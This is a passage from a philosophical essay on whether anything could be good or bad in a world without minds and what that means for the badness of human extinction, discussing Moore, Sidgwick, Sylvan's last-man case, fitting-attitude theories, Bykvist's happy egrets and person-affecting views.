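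Hurka also gives the example of someone who holds that whooping cranes are valuable, but that no number of them could make up for the total absence of humanity and its achievements. If every crane adds the same amount of value, enough cranes will outweigh us. To avoid this, a follower of Moore has to say that the flock as a whole has a negative value, which grows at exactly the rate needed to keep the total under a limit. Hurka finds this hopelessly artificial and thinks it much more natural to say that each crane is worth less the more cranes there are. On either view, a person can find value in a world without us and still regard our absence as a loss that nature cannot make up for.

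### Moore takes most of it back

Moore did not think the beautiful world was worth very much. In *The Ideal* he conceded to Sidgwick that the mere existence of beauty has a value "so small as to be negligible" compared with the value of being conscious of it. He wrote that the pleasures of human intercourse and the enjoyment of beautiful objects are by far the most valuable things we know. On this ranking, the end of all minds would remove nearly everything worth having. So in 1903 Moore had an excellent reason to think extinction worse than survival, but that reason had almost nothing to do with the value of unseen beauty.

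By 1912 Moore doubted even what remained of this view. He suggested that nothing seems to be good in itself unless it contains both some feeling and some other form of consciousness, and that nothing seems to be bad in itself unless it contains some feeling. If that is correct, the mountains in his example are not good and the filth is not bad, so we have no reason to create one world rather than the other. Moore had also held, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, that a basic claim about what is good cannot rest on evidence from any other claim. If our judgement about the two worlds is the only evidence there can be, it matters that Moore himself had stopped finding the example convincing.

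Beauty could still add value on Moore's later view, because a part with no value of its own can raise the value of a whole. A beautiful mountain could make a climber's experience better, but it would have no value once the last climber was gone.

The Oxford philosopher W. D. Ross adopted Moore's isolation method. According to Wikipedia's article on *The Right and the Good*, he counted four kinds of thing as good in themselves: pleasure, knowledge, virtue and justice, where justice means happiness in proportion to merit. The first three are states of mind, and justice is a relation between such states. A universe without minds would contain none of the four, so if Ross's list is complete, nothing in that universe is good in itself.

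### The last man

The best-known argument on the other side comes from environmental ethics. The New Zealand philosopher Richard Sylvan published it in 1973 under his earlier name, Richard Routley. The Ethics Centre's *Thought Experiment* (2021) retells his case of the last human alive, a man who spends his remaining time painlessly and efficiently killing every animal, plant and microbe he can find. Most people feel that he is doing something wrong.

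We can turn this into an argument for impersonal value:

1. The last man acts wrongly.
2. He harms no one and causes no suffering.
3. An act that harms no one and causes no suffering can be wrong only if it destroys something valuable in itself.
4. So some living things are valuable in themselves, even though nobody will be left to value them.

Sylvan himself was arguing against a principle that he found underneath most Western ethics. It permits people to do as they wish provided that they don't harm others or irreparably harm themselves. Premises 1 and 2 are enough to refute this principle, because together they imply that it permits something wrong. Premise 3 is needed only to draw a conclusion about value from the principle's failure.

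Premise 2 is false of the case as described, because a painless death still deprives a healthy dog of the rest of its life. A utilitarian who counts pleasure as well as pain can object to the loss of everything the dog would have enjoyed, although the Ethics Centre holds that even Jeremy Bentham, who founded utilitarianism and included animals in it, couldn't object to killing without suffering. To make premise 2 true, we should change the case so that the animals have already died out and the man destroys only plants. This version is less horrifying, but most people will probably still think he ought to leave the trees alone.

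Premise 3 is where the argument is most likely to fail. Perhaps the man acts wrongly because of what his behaviour expresses. Spending one's last years on pointless destruction is a bad way to live, whatever the trees are worth. Some followers of Kant explain our duties towards nature in roughly this way. The Ethics Centre replies that this is like saying bullying is wrong because it makes the bully a bad person, when the main problem is that the person bullied suffers. The comparison would be decisive if the last man had a victim, but the two sides disagree about whether a tree can be anything like a victim.

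Ross's theory makes the alternative explanation more precise. Orsi's *David Ross, Ideal Utilitarianism, and the Intrinsic Value of Acts* quotes Ross's claim that a right act has no intrinsic value when we contemplate it alone, and that any intrinsic value it has comes from its motive. If the same is true of wrong acts, the last man's campaign is bad because of his malice, a state of mind that ends when he dies. A follower of Ross could think the man made this history worse and still see nothing bad in the bare planet he leaves behind.

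Moore could not have made this move so easily. He thought the right act is always the one with the best consequences, so if the last man acts wrongly, he must leave the world worse than he could have left it. People who don't share that theory can say the man acts wrongly without saying anything about the value of the world he leaves, much as Schell judged only the act of extinguishing mankind.

We can test whether we are judging the outcome or the last man by removing him from the case. If an asteroid sterilised the planet the day after he died, anyone who no longer objected would have been objecting to him. Another philosopher, Mary Anne Warren, gives an example that The Ethics Centre also describes. In one version, a laboratory virus accidentally kills all humans and animals. In the other, it kills all the plants too. Warren thought the second outcome worse. Malice can't explain her judgement,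 because both are accidents, and neither can the fate of animals, because none survive in either version. Her case is stronger evidence for impersonal value than the last man case because she was comparing outcomes.

A planet with plants might evolve animals again, and someone could prefer it for the animals' sake, so we should stipulate that the sun will destroy the planet before that can happen. The question is then close to one that The Ethics Centre raises and leaves open, whether it is better for a garden to exist on a planet with no sentient life. People who say yes agree with Moore's 1903 view, while those who are indifferent agree with Sidgwick.

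Another way to resist the shrug is to deny that the garden is a case of value for no one. The Ethics Centre mentions the destruction of Juukan Gorge, a site in Australia sacred to the Puutu Kunti Kurrama and Pinikura people. It says Indigenous philosophical traditions treat this first as a harm to the land itself and second as a cause of human suffering. If land can be harmed, then a dead planet can be bad for the land, and we don't need impersonal value to explain what was wrong.

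The last man case doesn't tell us whether human extinction is bad. It takes extinction as given and is about how the last man should treat what he leaves behind. Someone who became convinced that forests are valuable in themselves might well conclude that forests would do better without us.

### Approving of a place because nobody is there

The defenders of the garden have so far treated its goodness as a property it has whatever anyone thinks. Some philosophers believe that there are no such properties, and that someone who calls a thing good is expressing an attitude towards it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Moore encountered this view late in life in the work of C. L. Stevenson. Stevenson's theory differs from the cruder idea that "this is good" *reports* the speaker's approval. If that idea were right, one person could call the garden good and another call it bad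 without disagreeing, since both could be telling the truth about themselves. Stevenson's theory can explain why they disagree, because people who express opposed attitudes are in conflict.

An attitude, like a computed score, can be about a time when nobody is left to have it. So even if value judgements express attitudes, it does not follow that a world without attitudes contains nothing good. For example, in 1992 the philosopher John O'Neill observed that people may value a wilderness because it bears no imprint of human activity, so our absence is part of what they value. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen added that such a place would keep its value from our point of view even if we could never visit it. Someone with this attitude can sincerely say, "That valley would be good even if there were no human beings." She is expressing approval of a valley without human beings, and nobody needs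 to be there for her to approve of it.

This view is simpler than the object view, whose defenders have to explain how a preference held today can give value to a forest that outlives us. Someone who expresses approval of the valley isn't claiming that her approval gives it value, so she doesn't have to explain how it could.

A realist like Moore will ask whether the valley would still be good if everyone had grown up loathing valleys. She can say yes, because her approval extends to valleys in worlds where people loathe them. The realist will take this as another expression of her present attitude, and he'll be right. But if her theory is correct, any answer to his question can only express the present attitude of the person giving it.

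### What could be good if nothing existed

Suppose we remove the valley too, along with the planet and everything else. There would then be no misery. If the absence of misery would be good, a fact about value could hold even if nothing existed, and the lack of an evaluator would not prevent it. But goodness seems to have to belong to something, and here nothing exists.

A standard theory, which Tucker (2024) calls *abstractionism* in *States of affairs and our connection with the good*, holds that only states of affairs, such as Lucy's being pleased, are good in themselves. On this view, states of affairs are abstract, somewhat like propositions, and have no location in space or time. They all exist necessarily, but only some *obtain*, meaning that the world is as they represent it. Roderick Chisholm held that there would be indefinitely many of them even if there were no concrete things.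 So if nothing concrete existed, the state of affairs that no one is miserable would exist and obtain, and an abstractionist could call it good.

Tucker rejects the theory, starting from an objection he traces to Ross. The state of affairs that everyone is happy exists whether or not it obtains. If the value of a thing depends only on its intrinsic features, and obtaining isn't one of them, then this state of affairs is just as good now as it would be if it obtained. But it is not good that everyone is happy, because not everyone is. Ralph Wedgwood, who defends abstractionism, argues that we need to compare states of affairs that don't obtain, such as Chris living to 85 in good health and Chris dying at 55, and that we can compare them only if both exist. Tucker answers that we can ask how good each would be *if* it obtained, without supposing that it already has any value.

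Tucker also argues that abstract states get whatever value they have from the concrete situations that make them obtain. For example, everyone's being happy is better when there are countless happy people than when there is only one, though the abstract state is the same in both cases. He therefore holds that value belongs to those concrete situations, which he calls facts, such as Lucy's actually being pleased. A fact has a time and a place and includes the people it is about.

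On this view an absence cannot be good or bad, because there are no negative facts, such as a fact of no one's being miserable. When people say it would be better for someone to be pleased than for no one to be, Tucker takes them to mean that someone's being pleased would be better than nothing, which he treats as equivalent to saying that it would have positive value. He acknowledges that he has to paraphrase "better for someone to be pleased than for no one to suffer" in the same way. He replies that a paraphrase only has to serve the same purpose as the original, not have the same meaning. That won't satisfy anyone who thinks freedom from misery is a good in its own right, because for that person the two original sentences serve different purposes.

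Extinction is also an absence. If Tucker is right, the centuries after extinction contain rocks, weather and perhaps animals, but humanity's absence is not a further thing that could be bad. He can still hold that the lives people would have led would have been good, which is enough to make extinction worse than a flourishing future. An abstractionist can go further and say that the state of affairs that no people exist is itself bad. Both sides can therefore rank extinction against survival, but the theory of what bears value affects whether we can call extinction *bad* or only *worse than* survival.

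### Whether anything is simply good

A more radical objection is that nothing is ever good or bad *as such*, whether or not there are minds. A red car is both red and a car, but a big flea is only big for a flea, and it shares no property of bigness with a big planet. "Good" often behaves like "big". A good burglar is good at burgling, but no one concludes that he is good. To know what a good toaster is, we need to know what toasters are for. The objector says that worlds aren't for anything, so nothing determines what "good" means in "a good world".

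Another version of the objection doesn't depend on grammar. The reason to treat a burn is that it hurts the person who has it. Learning that the pain is also impersonally bad gives no one a further reason to treat it. If the pain's being bad for that person already accounts for all our reasons, impersonal badness adds nothing.

The grammatical version overlooks that English speakers commonly apply "good" to whole clauses as well as to nouns. Tucker's example is "It is good that Linus is kind", which we can understand without knowing what Linus is for. "It would be bad if humanity died out" has the same form. This shows that we speak this way, though perhaps not that we mean anything by it.

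According to Hurka, Sidgwick took "good", used absolutely, to mean what all rational beings as such ought to aim at. This definition requires no view about the purpose of worlds. The question in Moore's example is then whether anyone able to choose between the two worlds ought to choose the beautiful one, which we can understand even if it is hard to answer. In *Principia Ethica*, Moore would have rejected the definition, because he thought goodness was a simple property that could not be analysed. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records that, in an unfinished preface to a second edition, he allowed that defining "good" as what one ought to desire would leave the essence of his position intact. Such a definition seems the best reply to the grammatical objection, which is most damaging if nothing more can be said about what goodness is.

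The charge of idleness is harder to answer. Badness as such may add nothing when someone is hurt, but the burn is the wrong test because it has a victim. We need a case in which no one is better or worse off whatever we do, such as the two unseen worlds. Whether impersonal goodness is idle in that case depends on whether we ought to choose the beautiful world. Moore and Sidgwick disagreed about that, so this version of the objection can't settle their dispute.

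### Where value comes from and where it can be

In his 1922 essay *The Conception of Intrinsic Value*, Moore thought that people who insist goodness is objective really believe that it is intrinsic, which is a stronger claim. For instance, it may be an objective fact that a building is the tallest in town, but being the tallest isn't intrinsic to it, because if a taller one is built, it stops being the tallest without changing at all.

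The argument about extinction also depends on distinguishing the claim that value is independent of everyone's attitudes from the claim that value can exist where there are no minds. A person can accept either claim and reject the other.

Sidgwick, Ross and the later Moore accepted that value is independent of anyone's attitudes, but they did not recognise value without minds. Moore still insisted in 1912 that to call something good is not to say that anyone has any attitude towards it. He also thought that goodness is found only where there is consciousness, and that this is true whatever anybody feels. On his view, drugging people into welcoming extinction would not change this fact, or the goodness of the affection and enjoyment about to end.

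The reverse combination is just as consistent, and both the defender of the object view and the admirer of the empty valley accept it. They don't believe in a goodness that is independent of what anyone cares about, but they can find something good in a place with no minds.

The original argument moves from a claim about where value comes from to a claim about where value can exist, and the second doesn't follow from the first. Anyone who says that the empty centuries contain nothing good or bad therefore has to defend that claim directly. Sidgwick did this by going through the things people call good and arguing that each ultimately involves conscious life. Someone persuaded by this has no reason to mourn the mountains, but will think that everything of value ends when conscious life does.

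## Whether an outcome with no agents can be a fitting object of favour

Sidgwick defined "good" as what all rational beings ought to aim at, which connects value with an attitude without making value depend on what anyone actually feels. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitting Attitude Theories of Value*, philosophers commonly trace the *fitting-attitude analysis* to Sidgwick and Franz Brentano. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen's *The Strike of the Demon* (2004) states the central idea of this analysis, that to be valuable is to be a fitting object of a pro-attitude. A pro-attitude is any way of being in favour of something, such as wanting it, enjoying it or trying to bring it about. An attitude is fitting when its object merits it, as a brave rescue merits admiration.

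On this analysis, human extinction would be bad if it merits a negative attitude such as regret or aversion. But it is unclear whether an outcome can merit an attitude if it leaves nobody to have one.

### Merit without taste

The fitting-attitude analysis lies between Moore's view that goodness can't be analysed and the subjectivist view that goodness depends on how people do or would respond. Like subjectivists, its defenders explain goodness in terms of a response, but they ask whether the thing merits that response.

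If a government drugged everyone into longing for extinction, a fitting-attitude theorist could say, without fixing the standard to an earlier date, that people now long for something that doesn't merit longing. The analysis is also compatible with nature having a value that doesn't depend on human feelings. Oddie, in *Thinking Globally, Acting Locally*, describes a way of combining the analysis with the view that a species or an ecosystem is valuable in proportion to its complexity and unity.

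Defenders of the fitting-attitude account also have to distinguish what merits an attitude from what makes the attitude useful. The philosopher Roger Crisp imagined a demon who will kill you unless you value a cup of mud. You have an excellent reason to value the mud, but the mud is still worthless. Many defenders reply that the threat doesn't make valuing the mud fitting, though some philosophers complain that they don't understand "fitting" in a way that would make this reply informative.

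### The happy egrets

The mud is a worthless thing that we have reason to value. In *No good fit*, Bykvist (2009) looked for the opposite, good things that nobody could fittingly favour. His best-known example is a world with happy egrets, a kind of heron, but no past, present or future agents. The egrets can feel pleasure, but we are to assume that they lack the psychology needed for fitting attitudes. The world therefore has no agents, even though it contains animals whose lives go well.

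We can set out the objection like this:

1. It is good that there are happy egrets but never any agents.
2. An attitude is fitting only if someone could have it without irrationality.
3. Nobody could favour this state of affairs without irrationality.
4. So something can be good even though it is not fitting to favour it.

If the argument works, the fitting-attitude analysis is false. The argument's second step is related to the principle that "ought" implies "can". Hurtig (2018), in *The fitting attitudes analysis of value*, calls the general principle "normativity implies can". The rationale is that a fact about what we should do or feel must be able to guide us, and it can't guide us towards something impossible.

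The third step depends on what favouring is, and Bykvist varied the example to fit different accounts of it. If favouring something means intentionally bringing it about, then nobody can favour the egrets' world, because anyone who intentionally brought it about would be an agent in its history.

Pursuing something seems more promising, because people often pursue things they never get. But Orsi's *Fitting Attitudes and Solitary Goods* reports an argument that it can't be fitting to pursue what can't be brought about, and that no one can bring about a world without agents. The same problem arises if desiring something means being disposed to bring it about.

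Perhaps to favour something is to be pleased that it is so. In one sense of the phrase, I can be pleased that it is raining only if it *is* raining. Suppose the world contains happy egrets but nobody who is ever pleased that anything is so. The egrets enjoy their fish, but they aren't pleased *that* there is fish. Nobody could be pleased, in this sense, that the world is like this, because it would then contain someone who is pleased that something is so.

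In a weaker sense, I can be pleased that I have won the lottery when I have only misread my ticket, because this kind of pleasure requires a belief but not a true one. A world could contain happy egrets but no past, present or future believers. Anyone who believed that this was the actual world would make her belief false by holding it. It would be irrational to hold such a belief, and Bykvist argued that it would therefore be irrational to be pleased that this was the actual world.

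### Leaving the absence of agents out of it

The egrets' happiness seems to provide all the value, so a defender of the analysis could say that the absence of agents is irrelevant. One can rationally be pleased that there are happy egrets. Hurtig discusses this proposal, which restricts the analysis to *basic* goods, those that don't derive their value from anything else. The larger state of affairs, happy egrets and no agents, is good only because it contains a basic good, so the analysis need not apply to it.

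Bykvist replied that this would be a radical revision. We often evaluate situations, outcomes, whole lives and perhaps whole worlds, and these are unlikely to be basic goods. A theory on which good outcomes and good lives don't merit our favour loses much of its appeal.

The restriction would be particularly awkward for anyone asking about extinction. A history that ends in extinction is an outcome of the larger kind, and some people think it is bad partly because of how it ends. Tom, who deducted 90 points if nobody was left to carry on music and science, counts the absence of agents as bad. Setting that absence aside because it contributes nothing would assume, without argument, that he is wrong.

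### Favouring one world from another

Bykvist himself recognised one more candidate, the emotional response people have to things they know don't exist when they daydream or read novels. Orsi argued in 2013 that we can favour the egrets' world in this way, by contemplating it as a mere possibility and taking pleasure in it. Anyone who found it plausible that the egrets' happiness is good was probably already doing something like this.

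Orsi explained why this attitude can be fitting when the others can't. To believe something is to take it to be actually the case, so a belief is irrational if it couldn't be true in a world where someone holds it. Contemplating something does not involve taking it to be actual, so someone can favour a world other than the one she is in. In the egret case the two worlds must differ, whereas most fictional characters could have existed alongside their readers.

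The philosopher Jonathan Dancy had earlier described a solitary evil, the sudden death of a person without friends or relatives, far from help. This seems bad even if nobody is in a position to grieve. We might say that people in that world would have reason to grieve if they knew. Orsi objected that if they knew, the death would no longer be solitary in the relevant sense, so the case would be a different one. He thought it better to say that we, who are reading about the death, can fittingly be sorry about it.

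Richard Rowland suggested a conditional version of the analysis. Roughly, a thing has value if valuing it would be called for were there any beings who could value it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents this as a way to account for the value of the egrets' pleasure, and it seems to work for that, because the pleasure could exist in a world with valuers. But when we evaluate the whole state of affairs, which includes both the happy egrets and the absence of valuers, adding valuers changes the case, just as adding mourners did.

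### How far away is the egret?

Even if we can favour the egrets' world by contemplating it, we still need to know how much it is fitting to favour it. People normally say that one thing is better than another, so a fitting-attitude theorist has to explain "better". The obvious explanation is that the better thing merits more favour. Bykvist's objection, known as the *distance problem*, is that how strongly it is fitting to respond to a thing depends partly on how distant it is from the person responding, whereas its goodness does not.

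It seems fitting to be more pleased by my own child's pleasure than by a stranger's child's equal pleasure, though neither is better. It may be fitting to be more upset by a recent accident that killed a few people than by the Punic Wars, which were much worse. And if 100 people actually died yesterday, it is fitting to be more upset by that than by a merely possible disaster that would have killed 101. A world we can only contemplate is also distant from us because it is merely possible.

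The natural remedy, as Orsi states it, is to say that something is good to degree *n* if it would be fitting to favour it to degree *n* when contemplating it from zero distance. We could try to reach zero distance by imagining the thing as actual, present and happening to us. But if an outcome involves many people over many centuries, imagining ourselves in one person's place puts us at a distance from all the others.

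Bykvist also considered placing the person who contemplates behind a *veil of ignorance*, so that she doesn't know who she is, what time it is or which world is actual. The political philosopher John Rawls used a similar device to ask which principles of justice people would choose if they didn't know their own place in society. Behind the veil, a parent doesn't know which child is hers, so she has no reason to favour her own.

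But some worlds can't be hidden behind the veil. Suppose there are *unhappy* egrets and no past, present or future contemplators. Anyone who contemplates this state of affairs knows that it isn't actual, because she is contemplating it, so she can't contemplate it from zero distance. On a standard treatment in logic, any statement about what would happen in an impossible situation is true. It is then true that if someone contemplated this state of affairs from zero distance, it would be fitting to favour it, so the egrets' misery would be good. We could say instead that such statements are neither true nor false, but then the misery would be neither good nor bad.

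Orsi replied that the veil should require us to disregard certain facts, not to forget them. A juror who has heard an inadmissible confession can't forget it, but she can disregard it when she reaches her verdict. Similarly, we can know that the egrets aren't actual and give that fact no weight when deciding what response their misery merits. It then merits displeasure, so it is bad.

Orsi used the same idea to answer another of Bykvist's examples. It is fitting to take more pleasure in happy gnomes if we believe they exist than if we merely imagine them, but their happiness is equally good in both cases. Orsi answers that we should also give no weight to whether we believe in the gnomes.

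This is a good reply, but it leaves open which facts we should ignore. We are to ignore whose child it is, what the date is, which world is actual and what we believe, but not how many egrets there are or how they feel. The obvious reason is that only the number of egrets and their feelings affect how good the outcome is, but choosing the facts by that test uses the notion of goodness to define goodness. Orsi acknowledged that the choice of facts needs more work. He could list the facts to ignore, but we would then want to know why the list contains those and no others.

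Bykvist concluded that the prospects for a non-circular analysis look bleak, and the distance problem seems to support him better than the egret example does. It arises for anyone with a child or a friend, so it doesn't depend on strange worlds. The philosopher Jonas Olson has suggested that friendship gives me a *reason* to prefer that my friend is rescued rather than a stranger, without making the preference fitting. If so, there is less for a veil to remove. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the preference does look fitting, in a way that valuing the demon's mud does not.

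Both philosophers returned to the subject in a volume of essays from Lund University. Bykvist (2023) reconsiders the analysis in *‘They Smiled at the Good and Frowned at the Bad’*, and Orsi (2023) discusses the egrets again in *Happy Egrets Strike Back?*

### Good and bad things here that nobody here can favour

In the egret case, we look from the actual world at a merely possible one. Andrew Reisner and Kent Hurtig ask instead about good or bad things in the actual world that nobody in it could fittingly respond to. If such things exist, the fitting response has to come from someone in another possible world who is thinking about ours.

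Reisner first argued this way in a 2015 paper on attitudes across worlds, and the draft chapter *against the first views* (Reisner 2023) gives simpler examples. In one, a powerful being relieves suffering around the world whenever she waves her left arm, provided that nobody ever favours her doing so. If anyone favours it at any time, the wave causes suffering instead. The wave is therefore good only if nobody favours it, so nobody in her world can favour a good wave. Reisner concludes that nobody has a reason to favour it, on the principle that a consideration is not a reason if it disappears as soon as we act on it.

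The wave may be good only as a means, so he adds a case about something good in itself. A god ensures that Xenophon will never love a particular person unconditionally if anyone ever favours his doing so. If unconditional love is good for its own sake and Xenophon does love that person unconditionally, then his love is good even though no one in his world could favour it without preventing it.

The usual reply is that people in *other* worlds can favour the wave or the love without affecting either. Reisner finds this very odd and points out that it gives only a *possible* reason to favour the wave, not an actual one. Defenders of the reply would therefore have to revise the version of the analysis that defines value by reasons. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Reisner's 2015 argument assumes that it can be fitting for someone to value a thing only if it would still be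 fitting once she valued it, and Rowland argues that this is false.

Hurtig gives an example that doesn't involve gods. There is presumably some important truth, *p*, that nobody will ever think about. It is bad, or at least we can coherently think it bad, that *p* is true and nobody ever has any attitude towards it. Nobody in the actual world can regret this particular fact, because anyone who regretted it would have to think about *p*, and then it would be false that nobody ever has any attitude towards *p*. We can regret the general fact that people neglect important truths, but that is a different fact.

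Hurtig asks how someone in another world who regretted the neglect of *p* for us could single out *our* world. That person has no causal connection with it, so nothing seems to make the regret about the neglect of *p* here rather than in some other world where people neglect it too. Orsi's reader didn't face this difficulty, because she had no particular egret world in mind and any world that fitted the description would do.

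Someone might answer that knowing *p* would be good but that not knowing it isn't bad. Hurtig replies that the same problem arises, because if the neglect of *p* is neutral, it merits indifference, and if it is merely worse than the alternative, the alternative merits preference. Either attitude would require someone to think about *p*. A hedonist, who thinks that to be good is just to be pleasant, avoids this problem because she does not define value in terms of a response.

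Hurtig presents this as an explanatory burden rather than a refutation, and his argument depends on the principle that normativity implies can, which he does not defend at length. The principle is convincing for obligations but less clearly applies to merit. If a woman dies trying to save a child in a shipwreck that leaves no survivors, her courage merits admiration, even if no one could ever know about it. A fitting-attitude theorist can likewise say that the egrets merit favour whether or not anyone could give it. But the analysis then loses some of its appeal. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen thought it an advantage that the analysis makes the demands of value unmysterious, and a merit that makes no demand on anyone is more mysterious.

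### An extinction that people can regret in advance

Suppose the last human beings die in the year 2500 and no agents exist afterwards. The egret objection does not apply, because this world has had agents. The attitudes that failed in the egret case are possible here. A person could deliberately cause extinction by releasing a virus, and other people could work to prevent it. Someone alive today can believe without contradiction that there will be no believers after 2500, because her belief exists before then. If she is right, she can also be sorry about it.

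People alive now can regret extinction from within the history in which it happens, without having to contemplate it from another possible world. It can be fitting to regret a past war or fear a future one, so a fitting attitude need not exist at the same time as its object.

On the fitting-attitude analysis, extinction can be bad even if no one foresees it. If humanity had died out fifty thousand years ago, before anyone had considered the possibility, no one would have regretted it. The extinction would still have been bad if regret would have been fitting, and someone alive then could have thought of extinction and regretted it. But nobody in that world could have regretted the more complicated fact that *humanity died out and nobody ever had any attitude towards this*. If an end that nobody ever thinks about is bad in some further way, the fitting-attitude theorist faces Hurtig's problem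 in explaining how, though she can still explain why the extinction itself was bad.

The distance problem does apply to extinction. It is probably fitting for us to be more distressed by extinction next century than by extinction in a million years, and more distressed by the end of our own species than by the end of equally thoughtful beings in another galaxy. To learn how bad our extinction would be, we would have to set aside the date and the fact that we are human. Someone behind the veil could keep her standards and still think that the loss of music merits regret, but she couldn't regret it more because the music was ours. A person whose regret about extinction is mostly loyalty to the species might therefore regret it much less behind the veil.

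This narrows the problem for the analysis but doesn't solve it. The analysis is supposed to hold for everything that is good or bad, so a single exception would refute it, even one in a world that never contained an agent. The better defence seems to be to accept that the egrets' happiness is good and favour it from another world, provided that someone can say without circularity what the veil should cover. Denying that the happiness is good seems worse, because it is hard to believe that it would become good if we added to the egrets' world one agent who lived in another galaxy and died a billion years before the first egret hatched.

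Even if all and only good things merit favour, they might merit it *because* they are good. Orsi and Garcia (2021), in *The explanatory objection to the fitting attitude analysis of value*, argue that value and fittingness have different explanations, since whether an attitude is fitting depends partly on the properties of the attitude. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen (2021) reply that the objection is mistaken. This dispute makes little difference to our question, because on either view extinction is bad if it merits regret.

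Someone who thinks that nothing is good or bad unless a judge finds it so also cannot use the egret example, because the objection assumes that something good can exist in a world without agents. She denies this, unless she counts egrets as judges. Without that assumption, the argument against the fitting-attitude analysis fails at its first step, and the analysis still allows people today to find extinction bad.

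The analysis leaves open whether extinction merits regret, and what about it would. Someone who thinks that nothing merits regret unless it harms somebody can accept the whole analysis and still not regret the prospect of a painless extinction that harms no one.

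## Value for someone, and what it leaves of the badness of extinction

Several philosophers have defended the view that whatever is good or bad is good or bad for somebody. If they are right, there is no impersonal value, and anyone who thinks extinction would be bad has to say whom it would be bad for.

### Who has to exist for anything to matter

Christine Korsgaard, who works in the tradition of Kant, is one of these philosophers. In *Grounds of Goodness*, Fix counts her as a *relationist*, someone who holds that things are valuable only for certain animals and never simply valuable. In a passage he quotes, she said that everything in a life is important because it matters to the creature living that life, and because that creature matters too. So every good thing must be good for some creature, but the creature may not have to be alive at the time. Suppose a composer's last quartet premieres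 ten years after her death. If the premiere is good for her, as many people would say, Korsgaard's view requires a subject to exist at some point in history, but not at every point.

Street (2006), in *A Darwinian dilemma for realist theories of value*, reached a related position by a different argument. Evolution has influenced what we value, and she argued that realists, who believe in evaluative truths independent of our attitudes, can't give a satisfactory account of how that influence relates to those truths. Antirealists don't have this problem. In a 2012 essay that Fix quotes, she wrote that "value is conferred upon the world by valuing creatures". This doesn't imply that value will disappear with the last such creature, because a creature might confer value on things that outlast it. On the object view, people do this when they want a forest to survive them. The conclusion that nothing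 would have value after extinction also requires the Coexistent view, on which value can't outlast the attitude that constitutes it.

Street's argument also gives us a reason to treat our horror of extinction as weak evidence that extinction is bad independently of our attitudes. Natural selection would presumably favour creatures that hated the thought of their descendants dying out, whether or not that was objectively bad.

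Fix's objection to Street is that, among the animals we know of, only human beings can value things in the way Street describes. If all value came from us, nothing could be good or bad for a fox after we had gone. But starvation is bad for an animal because of what it is like for that animal, and this was true before human beings evolved. Fix doubts that Street or the others who write in this way mean to deny it. On his view, human extinction by itself wouldn't end value for someone, because the other animals would still have good and bad lives.

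Theunissen (2023), in *Explaining the Value of Human Beings*, applies the relational view to human worth. She argues that human beings have worth because they can be good for themselves. They care about things and have aims, and by pursuing these well they live good lives, which are good for them. Many followers of Kant argue instead that what is good for people matters only because people have a value that isn't value *for* anyone. She replies that a novel can be good for a reader by enlarging her imagination and understanding, and that this fully explains the novel's value without mentioning the reader's own worth.

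Theunissen holds that the value of anything depends on its "actual or possible" contribution to someone's good. Whether anything keeps its value after extinction depends on what "possible" means. On a generous reading, a novel in a sealed library keeps its value because it would enrich a reader if there were one. This reading doesn't require a subject to exist in that outcome, or even anywhere. But she also writes that valuable things are beneficial or "stand to be beneficial", which suggests a real prospect of benefit. On that stricter reading, the novel loses its value when its last potential reader dies. On either reading, it isn't bad *for* the people who are never born that they don't get to be good for themselves.

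### Worse for no one

These theories are about what value is. To compare whole outcomes, people attracted to them often adopt the *person-affecting restriction*, the principle that one outcome can be worse than another only if it is worse for someone. *Offsetting the Harms of Extinction* (Da Silva 2015) considers a version that Derek Parfit formulated. In Schell's case of a peaceful dying out, the people who would have been born never exist, so extinction doesn't harm them. If it is no worse for the living either, then under the restriction it is no worse than survival.

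The best-known difficulty for the restriction arises even if humanity survives. Suppose a government can conserve the country's soil or exhaust it. Its choice will affect where people live, whom they meet and when they conceive. Handfield estimates in *A good exit* that after a hundred years or so, almost any policy will have produced a completely different set of people. If the government conserves the soil, the people of 2200 will have long, healthy lives, worth 80 each. If it exhausts the soil, people living now will be slightly richer, but the people of 2200 will have harder lives, worth 30 each, though they will still be glad to be alive.

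Exhausting the soil is worse for no one. The people whose lives are worth 30 could not have had lives worth 80, because they would never have existed if the country had conserved its soil. So the restriction implies that the exhausted country is no worse than the conserved one, which seems plainly wrong. Philosophers call this the *non-identity problem*.

It does not yet follow that extinction is bad. Someone could say that *if* there are going to be people in 2200, it is better that they be the well-off ones, but that there need not be any people. Similarly, if I throw a party, it should be a good one, but this is no reason to throw a party. Jeff McMahan, whose view Da Silva adopts, suggests that if there is a reason to create a better-off person rather than a worse-off one, there is also a reason to create the better-off person rather than nobody. On his view, coming into existence can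 be good for someone without being *better* for her than never existing, and the absence of such a person is an impersonal loss.

Not everyone will take that step. *Unfinished Business* (Knutzen 2023) mentions what John Broome calls the "intuition of neutrality", that adding happy people to the world makes it neither better nor worse. A person with this intuition can prefer the conserved country and still be unmoved by an empty one. But she has accepted that one outcome can be worse than another without being worse for anyone, so she can't deny that extinction is bad *just because* there would be no one for it to be bad for. She needs another reason, such as the neutrality intuition itself.

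### Early deaths and failed projects

Even someone who keeps the restriction can find a lot wrong with most extinctions. If a virus killed everyone next week, billions of people would lose years of life. Handfield rejects Epicurus's view that death is nothing to us and holds that death harms someone when it deprives her of a life that would have contained enough good, whether or not she is there to notice. So even a painless, instant extinction would be bad for nearly everybody.

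These harms give reasons to people other than the victims. Theunissen follows the philosopher Thomas Nagel in holding that anyone has a reason to want any other person to have food and shelter. Nagel thought that some goods, such as fulfilling an ambition to climb Kilimanjaro, give reasons only to the person with the ambition. Theunissen disagrees, because others can recognise the skill and trust that climbing involves as part of a good human life. If she is right, someone who denies impersonal value can still think that everybody has a reason to prevent the deaths.

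But an early death is no worse for the victim when everyone else is dying too. As Handfield points out, we would have just as much reason to prolong the last woman's life if she weren't the last. In principle, extinction could also come early without making any living person worse off. Da Silva imagines a case in which people must die early to have lives so good that they contain more well-being than longer lives would have.

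Extinction *as such* can be bad for people only through its effect on what they are trying to do. James Lenman, whom Handfield discusses at length, compares our dismay at imminent extinction with the dismay of people who had planned to have children and discover that they can't. Many human projects need successors. Someone who spends her life reviving a dying language, for example, has failed if nobody speaks it a generation later.

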